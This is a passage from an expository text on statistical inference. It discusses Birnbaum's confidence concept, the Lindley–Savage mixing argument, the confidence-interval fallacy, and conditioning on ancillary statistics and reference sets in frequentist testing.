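The geneticist and the manufacturer, however, have both seen their data. If the manufacturer finds eight defective lamps, the likelihood ratio is 509, so "weak" is a very poor description of his evidence.

Lindley constructed an example of the opposite. A measurement $x$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 under H1, and anywhere between 0.9 and 1.9 under H2. The test rejects H1 if $x$ is above 0.95 and rejects H2 otherwise, so α and β are both 0.05. If $x$ is 0.99, the test rejects H1, which on Birnbaum's scale is strong evidence for H2. But 0.99 is as probable under H1 as under H2, so it gives no reason to favour either. If $x$ were 1.01, H1 would be impossible, yet the report would be (reject H1 for H2, 0.05, 0.05) in both cases.

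Birnbaum had said that he valued (0.05, 0.05) tests because they guarantee strong evidence for one hypothesis or the other. In Lindley's example, the test gives no such guarantee. Whichever hypothesis is true, the measurement has a 10% chance of landing between 0.9 and 1.0, where it is useless. When H1 is true, every rejection of it comes from that range.

Pratt (1977) showed in *'Decisions' as Statistical Evidence and Birnbaum's 'Confidence Concept'* that calculating α and β from the data, as one does with a p-value, makes this problem worse. The observed α is then the p-value, and the observed β is the probability under H2 of a result at least as low as the actual one. Suppose that a measurement follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 under H1 and on 2.96 under H2. A measurement of 1.555 gives observed values of (0.06, 0.08), which Birnbaum used as an example of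 strong evidence. But 1.555 is barely past the halfway point of 1.48, and the likelihood ratio in favour of H2 is only 1.25.

When β is calculated from the observed result, a small β counts against H2, because the result is lower than would be expected under H2. A measurement of 1.645 has an observed α of 0.05. If H2 places the centre of the curve at 2, β is 0.36 and the likelihood ratio is about 3.6 in favour of H2. If H2 places the centre at 4, β falls to 0.009 and the same measurement favours H1 by about 4 to 1.

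Pratt inferred that Birnbaum must have meant values of α and β that the investigator chooses in advance. But then the pair is even less informative about the result. Pratt proposed a "Principle of Adequacy", under which a concept of evidence is inadequate if it doesn't distinguish between evidence of different strengths. Smith made the same complaint. In *Toward Error-Statistical Principles of Evidence in Statistical Inference* (2014), even Jinn, who is sympathetic to Birnbaum's aims, finds pre-data error probabilities inadequate for interpreting the actual outcome.

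Birnbaum's partial answer was a test with three possible verdicts. Suppose the best available tests include one with error probabilities of (0.01, 0.05) and another with (0.05, 0.01). He would report strong evidence for H2 if the (0.01, 0.05) test rejects H1, strong evidence for H1 if the (0.05, 0.01) test doesn't reject it, and "neutral or weak evidence" otherwise. If H1 is true, there is a 1% chance of strong evidence for H2, which he called a major error, and a 4% chance of the neutral verdict, a minor one. The chances of error are the same if H2 is true. The verdict alone gives a likelihood ratio of 95 in favor of the supported hypothesis when the evidence is strong, and 1 when it is neutral.

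This is an improvement, since borderline results no longer count as strong evidence. But Birnbaum admitted that it was still ad hoc. The confidence concept gives no reason to choose these two tests in particular, and he pointed out that adding a (0.02, 0.02) test would give four verdicts, splitting the neutral one into a verdict with a ratio of 3 in favour of H2 and another with a ratio of 3 in favour of H1. If one kept adding tests, the verdicts would become finer until each matched the likelihood ratio of the data themselves.

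Birnbaum acknowledged that the likelihood approach was more elegant, because it gives a direct interpretation to every value of the ratio. He had been closer to it in 1962, when he published a well-known theorem in support of the likelihood principle. Giere (1977), in *Allan Birnbaum's Conception of Statistical Evidence*, describes how he then moved away from it. By 1964 Birnbaum thought that any adequate concept of evidence must prevent a high probability of strong evidence against a true hypothesis, and that the likelihood principle could not ensure this. In 1970 he wrote to *Nature* that he was not now among the modern exponents of likelihood, and he crossed out the word "now" on the copies he sent to colleagues.

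His worry doesn't arise with only two fully specified hypotheses. Let $R$ be the set of outcomes that are at least $k$ times as probable under H2 as under H1. Then

$$P(R \mid H_1) = \sum_{x \in R} P(x \mid H_1) \le \frac{1}{k} \sum_{x \in R} P(x \mid H_2) \le \frac{1}{k}.$$

If the geneticist reports strong evidence for linkage only when the ratio is 20 or more, he will do so in at most 5% of cases where there is no linkage. If such a ratio can occur, it is also at least 20 times as probable under H2 as under H1. So the likelihood ratio satisfies the confidence concept here, and unlike the pair (α, β), it distinguishes a borderline result from an overwhelming one. Pratt mentioned the bound, and Birnbaum knew that this case was an exception. The bound can fail when H2 covers a range of possibilities and the investigator can pick whichever one fits the data best. Realistic linkage studies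 are usually of this kind, because the strength of linkage can vary.

### The Lindley–Savage argument

Neyman and Pearson left the balance between the two errors to the investigator, so one investigator may prefer error probabilities of (0.01, 0.05) and another (0.05, 0.01). Lindley and the American statistician Leonard Savage argued that anyone who makes such choices consistently already behaves like a Bayesian, who assigns probabilities to the hypotheses and minimizes expected loss. Lindley dates the argument to 1955.

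Suppose an investigator is indifferent between a test with (α, β) = (0.1, 0) and one with (0, 0.1). If she tosses a fair coin to choose between them, her probability of wrongly rejecting H1 is ½ × 0.1 + ½ × 0 = 0.05, and β is 0.05 for the same reason. Since she doesn't mind which test she uses, she shouldn't mind leaving the choice to a coin. So it seems she must regard (0.05, 0.05) as exactly as good as either original test.

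The full argument assumes, more generally, that if two tests are equally good, mixing each of them in the same proportion with any third test produces two equally good mixtures. For example, mixing (0.1, 0) and (0, 0.1) half and half with (0.5, 0.5) gives (0.3, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.3). If the tests are points in a square, with α on one axis and β on the other, the line between the two mixtures is parallel to the line between the original tests. Varying the third test and the proportions covers the whole square with parallel lines, and the investigator must be indifferent among all the tests on any one line.

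A Bayesian's preferences have the same form. If she gives the hypotheses probabilities $g_1$ and $g_2$, and the two errors would cost her $L_1$ and $L_2$, the expected loss from a test is

$$g_1 L_1\,\alpha + g_2 L_2\,\beta.$$

Tests with equal expected loss also lie on parallel lines. Indifference between (0.1, 0) and (0, 0.1) corresponds to $g_1L_1 = g_2L_2$. Savage concluded that the investigator is "a Bayesian, whether you thought you wanted to be or not". (Her choices reveal only the ratio of $g_1L_1$ to $g_2L_2$, however. Someone who considers H1 three times as probable as H2 will choose the same tests as someone who considers them equally probable but finds a wrongful rejection of H1 three times as costly.)

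The mixing assumption is very plausible for the lamp manufacturer. If he tosses a coin for each batch to decide which of two rules to follow, his average loss will be halfway between the average losses of the two rules, and he cares only about his average loss. Birnbaum accepted the assumption for decisions of this kind but denied that it holds for evidence.

### Two procedures with the same error rates

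Birnbaum imagined a geneticist mapping the genes that control certain immune reactions. She has strong evidence for the location of every gene but one, and she wants to know whether that gene lies on chromosome 1 (H1) or chromosome 2 (H2). She wants strong evidence for the whole map. With a (0.05, 0.05) test, she expects strong evidence whatever the result. A (0.1, 0) test might give her conclusive evidence for chromosome 1, but if the gene is on chromosome 2, she can get only the weak evidence of (reject H1 for H2, 0.1, 0). The (0, 0.1) test has the reverse problem. So she is indifferent between those two tests and prefers (0.05, 0.05) to both, which contradicts the mixing assumption.

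Birnbaum also described a geneticist with the opposite preference. If the evidence for all the other genes is conclusive, she may want a chance of completing the map with certainty. A (0.05, 0.05) test can't give her that, but each of the other tests might.

The ratios in the table show how both preferences can be sensible. Suppose H1 is true. A single (0.05, 0.05) test gives a correct verdict in 95% of uses and a wrong one in 5%, always with a ratio of 19. Tossing a coin between the (0.1, 0) and (0, 0.1) tests also gives a wrong verdict in 5% of uses, but with a ratio of only 10. Its correct verdicts are conclusive in 45% of uses and have a ratio of 10 in the other 50%. The two procedures have identical error rates but produce quite different evidence. Averaging the error probabilities over the coin toss discards the information about which test led to the verdict, which the geneticist needs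 and the manufacturer doesn't.

Kyburg noticed that how we should read a test result depends on whether the investigator knows which test she ran. He imagined a single insect of a species that breeds only once, whose genes can be studied by crossing it with strain A or strain B. The two crosses are tests with error probabilities (0, 0.1) and (0.1, 0). If the experimenter tosses a coin to choose a cross and then makes it, she knows which test she ran, and her result has that test's error probabilities. But if the strains look alike, and she puts the insect in a bottle with one mate from each and lets it breed with either, she won't know which cross took place. Her result then has error probabilities (0.05, 0.05).

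Kyburg concluded that one couldn't restore the mixing assumption by measuring losses in units of knowledge instead of dollars. That is true if the loss depends only on whether the verdict is right. But a Bayesian can assign a value to the strength of the evidence she expects to obtain, and she may then share either geneticist's preferences. Birnbaum's examples therefore block one argument for Bayesian theory, but they aren't evidence against the theory itself.

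Smith thought Birnbaum had misunderstood the purpose of the argument. He remembered it as a kind of missionary effort, aimed at statisticians who already used α and β to measure how convincing a result is. If conviction depends on α and β alone, the mixture and the single test must be equally convincing. Birnbaum avoided this conclusion by also considering which test was used, and so gave up the assumption that the argument addressed. Smith thought nobody should hold this assumption anyway, and both he and Lindley called the argument irrelevant because they thought Bayesian theory had better foundations elsewhere.

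Lindley still objected to the preference for (0.05, 0.05). Suppose that $x$ can be 0, 1 or 2, with probabilities 0.9, 0.1 and 0 under H1, and 0, 0.1 and 0.9 under H2. Rejecting H1 when $x$ is 1 or 2 gives (0.1, 0), and rejecting it only when $x$ is 2 gives (0, 0.1). To get (0.05, 0.05), one has to toss a coin to decide whenever $x$ is 1. On Birnbaum's stated preferences, the result with the coin toss would be better evidence, although the coin has nothing to do with either hypothesis.

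Birnbaum could avoid this because he endorsed the general refusal to use randomized tests in his 1970 letter, which Giere quotes. The geneticist could report that $x$ was 1, which is neutral between the hypotheses. But she can't tell from the pair (0.05, 0.05) that this result is neutral. She has to look at the data and their probabilities under each hypothesis, as Lindley wanted.

### What the defence costs

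Pratt accepted for the sake of argument that Birnbaum had answered Lindley and Savage. Lindley and Savage had worked within Neyman and Pearson's framework, in which one compares tests by their error probabilities. If that framework is wrong for scientific evidence, it can't support scientists' standard methods either. Pratt argued that Bayesian theory has other supports, but that standard practice has no other widely accepted framework definite enough to bring order to it. In his view, rejecting the framework would mean returning to the chaos of the 1920s.

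This is largely right, though Pratt overstates what would be lost. Birnbaum thought that a test with smaller error probabilities is better on either interpretation, and a scientist planning a study has good reason to agree. Neyman and Pearson's 1933 result also still proves that the likelihood ratio is the right quantity for separating two hypotheses. But some of their recommendations make sense only on the behaviouristic reading. If the lamp manufacturer wants α to be exactly 0.05, the most powerful test requires him to withhold every batch with four or more defectives in the sample, and to hold a lottery for those with three, withholding about 56% of them. A lottery may suit a factory, but a geneticist could not persuade anyone by using one to decide whether borderline data were evidence of linkage.

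Pratt also asked why an objective probability of "rejection" should be so vital if the scientist isn't really rejecting anything. Birnbaum answered that scientists want to control the probability of strong but misleading evidence, and he thought likelihood and Bayesian methods failed to provide that control. He suggested that imagining a long series of tests helps an investigator understand the evidence from a single test, but he described the connection only as "somewhat abstract" and indirect. He did not think the meaning of a result was reduced to its place in such a series.

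## What a long-run guarantee says about a single case

Birnbaum left it unclear how a long series of tests bears on one result. Many researchers mistakenly think that if a procedure is right 95% of the time, they can be 95% confident in the result it has just given them. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review, reports that such misreadings are common in every group surveyed, including people with long experience.

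Confidence intervals, which Neyman introduced in the 1930s, are the easiest place to examine this step. Suppose the readings of a laboratory balance scatter around the true weight $\theta$ in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 milligram. A reading $X$ then falls within 1.96 milligrams of the true weight 95% of the time, so

$$P_\theta(X - 1.96 \le \theta \le X + 1.96) = 0.95 \quad \text{for every } \theta.$$

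If a chemist always reports the range from 1.96 below her reading to 1.96 above it, the range will contain the true weight in 95% of her weighings. This percentage is the **coverage** of her procedure. If the balance reads 52, she reports that the weight is between 50.04 and 53.96. The weights in this range are also the ones that a two-sided test at the 5% level would not reject.

### An argument with a gap

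Written out, the chemist's reasoning is:

1. The procedure produces intervals that contain the true value in 95% of uses.
2. The procedure produced the interval from 50.04 to 53.96.
3. Therefore she should be 95% confident that the true value is between 50.04 and 53.96.

Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues (2015), in *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals*, call this the "Fundamental Confidence Fallacy". They refute it with a "trivial" procedure, adapted here to 95%. The chemist ignores the balance and rolls a twenty-sided die. If it shows 20, she reports the empty set, an interval containing no numbers. Otherwise she reports the whole number line. Her coverage is exactly 95%, whatever the weight is. But she should never be 95% confident in her report, because the whole line is certain to contain the weight and the empty set is certain not to. Neither report tells her anything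 about the weight.

Neyman could reject this procedure for the same reason he rejected the roulette wheel, which is that he preferred procedures that often exclude false values. The die excludes any given false weight only 5% of the time, while the balance excludes a weight that is 4 milligrams too high about 98% of the time. This is a good reason to use the balance, but it doesn't fix the argument, which relies only on coverage.

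Procedures that do use the data can have the same defect. Pawitan, Lee and Lee (2021), in *Epistemic confidence, the Dutch Book and relevant subsets*, consider an unknown whole number $\theta$ and two observations, each equally likely to be $\theta-1$, $\theta$ or $\theta+1$. The interval from the smaller observation to the larger misses $\theta$ only if both observations are $\theta-1$ or both are $\theta+1$. This happens two times in nine, so the coverage is 7/9, or about 78%. But if the observations are 3 and 5, $\theta$ must be 4, so the interval certainly contains it. If both are 3, the interval is the single number 3, and when the two observations are equal, the interval contains $\theta$ only a third of the time.

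### Neyman's refusal

Neyman never accepted the step to 95% confidence in a single interval. In *Outline of a Theory of Statistical Estimation* (1937), which Morey and colleagues quote, he asked whether the probability that the true value lies between the calculated limits is still 95% once the sample has been drawn. He answered "obviously in the negative", for the reason he later gave Fisher using the example of two coin throws. The interval from 50.04 to 53.96 either contains the weight or does not, and in Neyman's view the chemist should state that it does and act as if she knew this.

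This position is consistent, but it is hard to live by. A coin that has landed under a cup is also either heads or tails, and most people would still consider even odds fair. Lee (2026), in *Confidence as Forecast*, argues that frequentists can say something similar about an interval. Suppose the chemist must forecast whether each of her intervals covers the true weight, and her penalty is the squared difference between her forecast $q$ and the outcome (1 if the interval covers, 0 if it doesn't). Her average penalty is

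$$0.95(1-q)^2 + 0.05q^2.$$

The average penalty is smallest, at 0.0475, when $q$ is 0.95. Neyman advises stating that the interval covers the true value. Lee treats this statement as a forecast of 1, which has an average penalty of 0.05. That is only slightly higher, but a logarithmic penalty would be infinite if a forecast of 1 turned out wrong.

The penalty is still an average over many intervals, so Lee has given a behaviouristic justification for a forecasting rule. It shows that 95% is the best forecast for someone who must give the same one every time. But Lee would change his forecast to 1 if the interval were the whole number line.

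### One draw from two packs

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce discussed this problem in 1878. Like Neyman, he thought that probability belongs to a kind of inference that people repeat indefinitely and has no meaning in a single case. But he saw that this view has trouble with a man who gets only one draw, from either of two packs of cards. One pack contains 25 red cards and one black, and the other contains 25 black cards and one red. A red card will bring him eternal happiness, and a black card everlasting misery.

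The man would be foolish not to choose the mostly red pack. Yet if probability has no meaning in a single case, it is hard to say why this choice is right. If he draws the black card anyway, he can say he followed reason, but Peirce thought this would only show that his reason was worthless.

Peirce noticed that ordinary life differs from this example only in degree. Everyone makes a finite number of risky inferences before dying, so nobody can be sure that his own successes will match the probabilities. Peirce concluded that logic requires people to care about more than their own fate. If the man identifies his interests with those of an unlimited community, he can judge his choice as a policy for everyone who might face it, and that policy will save 25 of every 26 people. Peirce wrote that "logic is rooted in the social principle". The man doesn't have to be a hero himself, as long as he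 reasons as someone who cared equally about all these cases would.

In 1903 he still denied that probabilities apply to single cases. In *MS 472*, a lecture manuscript from that year, he discussed a lady who is afraid to board a steamer. He thought it was a good argument to tell her that only one passage in thousands seriously harms a passenger. But he called it a serious error of logic to say that the doctrine of chances teaches what is wise in an individual case.

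Peirce's community gives a standards laboratory, or science as a whole, a good reason to care about coverage. It is less convincing for the man with the cards, because choosing the mostly black pack would be just as foolish if he cared about nobody else. The 25 in 26 figure seems to bear directly on his own draw. He differs from the chemist with the die in what he knows, because he has to choose before he sees a card. If he had glimpsed the card, the makeup of the pack would no longer matter, just as the 95% coverage doesn't matter to someone whose confidence set is empty.

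### Before and after the trial

The philosopher Ian Hacking used this difference to criticize Neyman and Pearson. In *Logic of Statistical Inference* (1965), he held that their tests are "suitable for before-trial betting, but not for after-trial evaluation". He thought that someone betting on whether a test will err should use its error probabilities, but that once the data are in, she should ask how well they support each hypothesis. Hacking measured this support by likelihood, and thought that a test should reject a hypothesis only if the data support some rival much better.

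A simple example shows how the two can conflict. Suppose an experiment has three possible outcomes:

| Outcome | Probability under H1 | Probability under H2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.02 |
| B | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| C | 0.95 | 0.08 |

A test that rejects H1 only when B occurs has an α of 0.05 and a power of 0.90, so it is a good bet beforehand. But if A occurs, the test doesn't reject H1, even though A is impossible under H1.

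In *On After-Trial Criticisms of Neyman-Pearson Theory of Statistics*, Mayo (1982) replied that Hacking's own examples use tests that Neyman and Pearson wouldn't recommend. In the table, rejecting H1 for A as well would raise the power to 0.92 without raising α. She granted that other examples show a real conflict, including Lindley's measurement of 0.99, where the test was most powerful. But such a conflict refutes Neyman and Pearson only if their theory ought to satisfy Hacking's criterion. They would deny that it should, because they hold that the error probabilities of a procedure justify the inferences drawn from it. Mayo also pointed out that likelihood can favour absurd hypotheses. If a coin lands heads once, the hypothesis with the highest likelihood is that it has heads on both sides.

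Mayo is right that critics can't refute a theory by showing that it fails at something it wasn't meant to do. But in defending the theory this way she also gives up the step to 95% confidence, since she agrees that error probabilities don't measure how probable or well supported a particular inference is. As Mayo notes, Hacking later abandoned his likelihood theory. But his distinction doesn't depend on that theory, because a Bayesian can also say that a good bet before the trial may be a bad one afterwards.

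### Reliable methods and single samples

The idea that an inference is justified by the procedure behind it resembles reliabilism, a theory in the philosophy of knowledge. *Evaluating Defaults* summarizes the 1979 account by Alvin Goldman, reliabilism's best-known advocate, in which a belief is justified if a reliable cognitive process produced it. Reliability here usually means reliability in the actual world, which the believer may be unable to check.

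Lin (2024), in *Frequentist Statistics as Internalist Reliabilism*, argues that statisticians can use a standard they can check. If an urn holds 100 marbles, there are 101 possible shares of red marbles. A statistician testing a claim about that share can calculate how reliable her test would be under each possibility, without knowing which is true. Coverage is this kind of guarantee, because it holds for every $\theta$. Lin adds that statisticians aim for the highest standard of reliability that a problem allows, which would rule out the die.

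Lin's account explains well why the chemist should use her procedure, but it concerns the justification of methods and doesn't establish how confident she should be in one result. Methods with different reliability can produce the same result. *Point Mass in the Confidence Distribution* (2023) gives an example with a quantity that can't be negative. One procedure always gives a range from zero to an upper limit and has 95% coverage. Another has the same upper limit but also calculates a lower one, and its coverage is 90%. When the observed value is small, the lower limit is zero too. For an observed value of 2, both procedures give the range from 0 to 3.451. Two scientists who used different procedures on the same data would therefore attach different levels of confidence to the same interval, and it is hard to see how both could be right about the quantity itself.

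Vos and Holbert (2019), in *Frequentist Inference without Repeated Sampling*, offer a more direct defence that doesn't require repetition. They imagine an urn with one ball for every sample an investigator could have drawn from a population. Each ball carries the interval its sample would give, and 95% of these intervals contain the true value. The investigator has drawn one ball at random, so the 95% is a proportion of the balls. In the same way, a poker player in a televised final had a 14% chance of winning because 6 of the 44 remaining cards would help him, which nobody had to imagine repeated deals to work out.

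They read p-values in the same way. In one of their examples, investigators divide 60 patients at random into two groups of 30 and give each group a different treatment. In one group 25 patients respond well, and in the other 17 do. If the treatments had the same effect on each patient, 4.7% of the possible divisions would produce a difference at least this large. The p-value is therefore 0.047, and it is a probability because the investigators chose the division at random.

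Vos and Holbert also answer Neyman's claim that probability no longer applies once the data have been observed. In their example, a professor buys every ticket in a lottery with 1,000 numbers and divides them among 50 envelopes, one for each student. After the draw, but before anyone opens an envelope, a student says he has a 1 in 50 chance of holding the winning ticket. His envelope already either contains the ticket or doesn't, but Vos and Holbert see no reason to correct him.

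But when another student opens an envelope, Bob's chance changes to 1 in 49 or to zero. Vos and Holbert therefore accept the 95% reading of an observed interval only if the investigator has no further information from the population, not even a second interval.

This reading handles Peirce's puzzle well, because the 25 in 26 is a proportion of the cards in the pack. But it needs a real random draw, and *Statistical Inference* (2011) objects that this picture of inference fits only a small part of the real world. The chemist, for instance, didn't draw her measurement from a population of measurements. The condition about further information is also too narrow, since the chemist may know something about the object from another source.

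### The Bayesian answer

Suppose the object on the balance is a tablet from a production line, and the true weights of the tablets follow a bell curve centered on 48 milligrams with a standard deviation of 1 milligram. Only about one tablet in 400 will give a reading of 52 or more. When one does, the most likely explanation is that the tablet is somewhat heavy and the reading is somewhat too high.

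Bayes' theorem combines the distribution of weights before the reading (the prior) with the reading to give a new distribution (the posterior). If the prior has mean $\mu$ and variance $\tau^2$, and the balance has a variance of 1, the posterior after a reading $x$ is a bell curve with

$$\text{mean} = \frac{\mu/\tau^2 + x}{1/\tau^2 + 1}, \qquad \text{variance} = \frac{1}{1/\tau^2 + 1}.$$

For this tablet, the mean is 50 and the standard deviation is about 0.71, so the probability that the weight is between 50.04 and 53.96 is about 48%. If the reading had been 48, the chemist's interval would have contained the weight with a probability of 99.4%. The average of these probabilities over all tablets is still 95%.

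Sosa, Martínez and Cruz-Reyes (2025) stress in *The Bayesian Way* that the posterior gives direct probability statements about unknown quantities without appealing to repeated sampling. But the chemist needs a prior to get a posterior. The statistician Arthur Bowley raised this problem when Neyman presented confidence intervals in 1934. He wondered whether the "confidence" was a "confidence trick", because finding the chance that the true value lies within the limits requires a prior probability, "the very thing that is supposed to be eliminated". The factory's records can supply a prior for the tablets, but physical constants aren't drawn from a population that could supply one. If the chemist spreads her prior evenly over all possible weights, the posterior probability of her interval is exactly 95%. In this example, the intuitive reading is therefore correct for someone who starts with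 no relevant information about the weight.

The statistician Roderick Little and others have recommended a compromise called **calibrated Bayes**. The investigator uses the posterior to make statements about the individual case, and long-run frequencies to check the model behind the posterior. The model of the tablets predicts that two or three readings in a thousand will be above 52. If the chemist finds thirty, the model is wrong, and she shouldn't trust the figure of 48%. She can also reweigh a batch on a much better balance and count how many of her 95% posterior intervals contain the true weights.

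*Confidence, Statistical Evidence and Relative Belief* (2026) similarly separates two tasks. It first measures evidence by how the data change the probability of a hypothesis, then calculates how often this measure would mislead, using quantities analogous to α and power.

Such checks can expose a bad model, but a model can pass them and still be wrong about the case in hand. Only two or three tablets in a thousand have readings above 52, so the model could be badly wrong about those tablets and still look well calibrated overall. The die would also pass a check of average coverage.

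### The missing premise

The chemist's argument also depends on the premise that she knows of no feature of this weighing that is associated with a higher or lower rate of coverage than the procedure has overall.

Pawitan and colleagues explain this kind of condition with a bet. Suppose someone offers a ticket for 78 cents that pays a dollar if the interval from 3 to 5 contains $\theta$. Anyone who notices that the observations are two apart will buy it, because it is certain to pay. The coverage is a safe price only if the data have no "relevant" feature, meaning one that shifts the coverage in the same direction whatever the true value is. The complete data are not such a feature. Given all the data, the coverage is either 0 or 1, as Neyman said, but someone unsure of the true value can't tell which, and so can't use this to set a better price.

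The conclusion doesn't follow by deduction even with the extra premise. A strict follower of Neyman or Peirce can still refuse to assign a number to a single case, but he then has little advice for a selfish man choosing between the two packs.

The proof of coverage can't supply the missing premise, because the proof is the same for every interval the procedure produces, while the premise depends on what a particular person knows. Someone who finds the tablet on the floor and has no idea what such tablets weigh could reasonably be 95% confident that its weight is between 50.04 and 53.96, but the chemist who knows the production line should put the probability at 48%.

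## Which repetitions should count

The chemist can still use frequencies when she knows something relevant about a weighing, but she has to decide which weighings to count. The **reference set** of an error rate is the set of imagined repetitions used to calculate it. Pearson's two figures for the naval shells, 5.2% and 2.5%, differ because he counted only repetitions with seven failures in total in the first analysis and let that total vary in the second.

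The two readings of a test lead to different reference sets. Someone who wants a rule for acting will include every occasion when they expect to use it. Someone who wants to know what one result indicates will include only repetitions similar to the case in hand, and must then define what counts as similar.

### A coin and two balances

The best-known example comes from Cox's *Some Problems Connected with Statistical Inference* (1958). An investigator tosses a fair coin to choose between a precise and an imprecise instrument for measuring a quantity, and she knows which one she used. Mayo, in *Cox's (1958) weighing machine example*, gives a simpler version with two bathroom scales. One is always right and the other is right half the time, so someone who picks a scale by tossing a coin gets a correct reading 75% of the time. But that figure is of little use to someone who knows she is on the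 scale that is right only half the time.

Cox didn't specify the numbers, so suppose the chemist is testing whether an object has exactly its nominal weight (H1) or is 1 milligram too heavy (H2). Each reading shows the excess over the nominal weight, with a standard deviation of 1 milligram on the imprecise balance and 0.1 milligrams on the precise one. She wants α to be 5%.

She could use a *conditional* test, which has an α of 5% on each balance separately. It rejects H1 if the reading is more than 1.64 standard deviations above zero on whichever balance she used. Or she could look for the most powerful test over the whole procedure, coin toss included. By Neyman and Pearson's lemma, that test applies a single cutoff to the likelihood ratio. For a reading $x$ on a balance with standard deviation $\sigma$, the ratio of H2 to H1 is

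$$\exp\!\left(\frac{x - 0.5}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

A cutoff of about 2.2 gives an overall α of 5%. On the imprecise balance, the ratio reaches this cutoff at 1.28 milligrams. On the precise balance, the ratio climbs so steeply that it passes the cutoff just above half a milligram, about 5 standard deviations from zero. False rejections almost never happen there, so nearly all of the chemist's permitted errors can occur on the imprecise balance.

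| | Conditional test | Most powerful overall test |
|---|---|---|
| Cutoff, imprecise balance | 1.64 mg | 1.28 mg |
| Cutoff, precise balance | 0.164 mg | about 0.5 mg |
| α, imprecise balance | 5% | 10% |
| α, precise balance | 5% | under 0.0001% |
| α, average | 5% | 5% |
| Power, imprecise balance | 0.26 | 0.39 |
| Power, precise balance | nearly 1 | nearly 1 |
| Power, average | 0.63 | 0.69 |

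Both tests wrongly reject about 50 of every 1,000 objects that have the nominal weight. But the overall test catches about 65 more of every 1,000 that are too heavy. A laboratory that cares only about how many errors it makes in total should prefer the overall test.

Suppose the coin toss selects the imprecise balance and the reading is 1.4 milligrams. The overall test rejects H1 and the conditional test doesn't. The chemist can report a rejection "at the 5% level" only because that rate also counts weighings she might have made on the other balance. On the balance she did use, the same rule rejects a true hypothesis 10% of the time.

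Cox considered the overall test acceptable if the aim is to make statements by a rule with specified long-run properties, although he doubted that these particular properties were sensible ones to specify. If the aim is to say "what we can learn from the data that we have", he thought the test "is surely no good".

His doubt about the long-run properties is reasonable, because the overall test is best only against an excess of about 1 milligram. If the object is 0.3 milligrams too heavy, the conditional test has an average power of about 0.50 and the overall test only 0.09. The precise balance can easily detect an excess that small, but the overall test does not reject on any reading from it below half a milligram.

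The conditional test can also be criticised. On the precise balance it rejects H1 at a reading of 0.17 milligrams, which is more than a hundred trillion times as probable under H1 as under H2. Rejecting H1 at that reading makes sense only if excesses smaller than 1 milligram are possible. Cox noted that methods based on the likelihood ratio alone avoid the choice between the two tests, since the ratio is the same with or without conditioning. For the reading of 1.4 milligrams, the ratio is about 2.5 in favour of H2, which is weak evidence on any reference set.

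Cox added in *Principles of Statistical Inference* (2006) that the case for conditioning is just as strong if nobody knows the probability with which the instrument was selected. The overall test can't average over the instruments without that probability, but the conditional test doesn't use it.

### Two observations and the distance between them

The same problem can arise without a coin toss. Suppose two observations are each equally likely to fall anywhere within half a unit of an unknown centre $\theta$. The interval between them misses $\theta$ only when both fall on the same side of $\theta$, so its coverage is 50%.

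Let $r$ be the distance between the observations. Neither observation can be more than half a unit from the centre, so their midpoint can be at most $(1-r)/2$ from it. Given $r$, the midpoint is equally likely to be anywhere in that range. The interval contains $\theta$ if the midpoint is within $r/2$ of it, which gives

$$P(\text{interval contains } \theta \mid r) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{r}{1-r} & \text{if } r \le \tfrac12,\\[2mm] 1 & \text{if } r > \tfrac12. \end{cases}$$

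If the observations are 0.05 apart, this probability is about 5%. If they are more than half a unit apart, which happens a quarter of the time, the interval is certain to contain the centre. The average over all distances is 50%, but only a distance of one third gives exactly that figure.

The textbook chapter *Conditionality* gives a version with five observations ranging from 0.01 to 0.99. The interval between these extremes has 93.75% coverage, yet the centre must lie between 0.49 and 0.51. The chapter calls the standard interval "silly".

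There are also many different procedures with 50% coverage. If the observations are 10.2 and 10.9, the centre must be between 10.4 and 10.7. One 50% procedure reports the range from 10.2 to 10.9. Another always reports the midpoint plus or minus 0.146, which here is about 10.404 to 10.696. A third adjusts its width to the distance between the observations and reports 10.475 to 10.625. Morey and colleagues point out that if nested intervals like these each had a 50% chance of containing the true value, there would be no chance that the value lay inside the widest and outside the narrowest. Given the distance of 0.7, the three intervals contain the centre with probabilities of 100%, about 98% and 50%. Of the three procedures, only the third has 50% coverage at every distance.

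### Ancillary statistics and recognisable subsets

Neither the choice of balance nor the distance $r$ gives the investigator any information about the unknown quantity by itself, but each indicates how much she can learn from the rest of the data. Fisher called such a feature an **ancillary statistic**. Its distribution doesn't depend on the unknown quantity. Cox's definition also requires it to be part of the minimal sufficient statistic, the shortest summary of the data that loses no information about the unknown quantity. This excludes irrelevant features such as the colour of the chemist's coat.

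Fisher advised conditioning on an ancillary statistic, that is, counting only repetitions in which it has its observed value. (A version of this advice is a premise of Birnbaum's theorem about the likelihood principle.) Statisticians routinely do this without comment. For example, when they study how crop yields depend on rainfall, they usually treat the observed rainfall as fixed, although it would have been different in another year. *Ancillarity*, by Lehmann and Scholz, shows that any experiment with an ancillary statistic is mathematically equivalent to one like the coin and the balances, in which chance first selects an experiment, with known probabilities, and the investigator then performs it.

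Conditioning also answers one objection to Birnbaum's account of evidence. In Lindley's example, a measurement of 0.99 was equally probable under both hypotheses, yet the test rejected H1 with error probabilities of (0.05, 0.05). Both hypotheses give a 10% probability to measurements between 0.9 and 1.0, so whether a measurement falls in that range is ancillary. Within the range, the test has error probabilities of (0.5, 0.5), which Birnbaum called worthless. Outside it, the test never errs. Conditional error rates therefore describe 0.99 and 1.01 correctly, although the overall rates are the same for both.

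It can't do the same for the lamp manufacturer. If the share of defective lamps can take any value, no feature of the count is ancillary, so we can't separate three defectives from eight by conditioning on one. *A note on recent criticisms to Birnbaum's theorem* (2017) gives other examples in which a conditional analysis is clearly desirable but no useful ancillary statistic exists. Some statisticians have therefore conditioned on the strength of the evidence itself, which leads to a different kind of conditional error probability.

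By Fisher's definition, to state a probability is to place a case in a set with a known proportion and to assert that no subset with a different proportion "can be recognized" (quoted in Lehmann, 1993, *The Fisher, Neyman-Pearson Theories of Testing Hypotheses*). Weighings on the imprecise balance are a **recognisable subset** of all weighings, so Fisher would not have accepted an error rate averaged over both balances as a probability for either.

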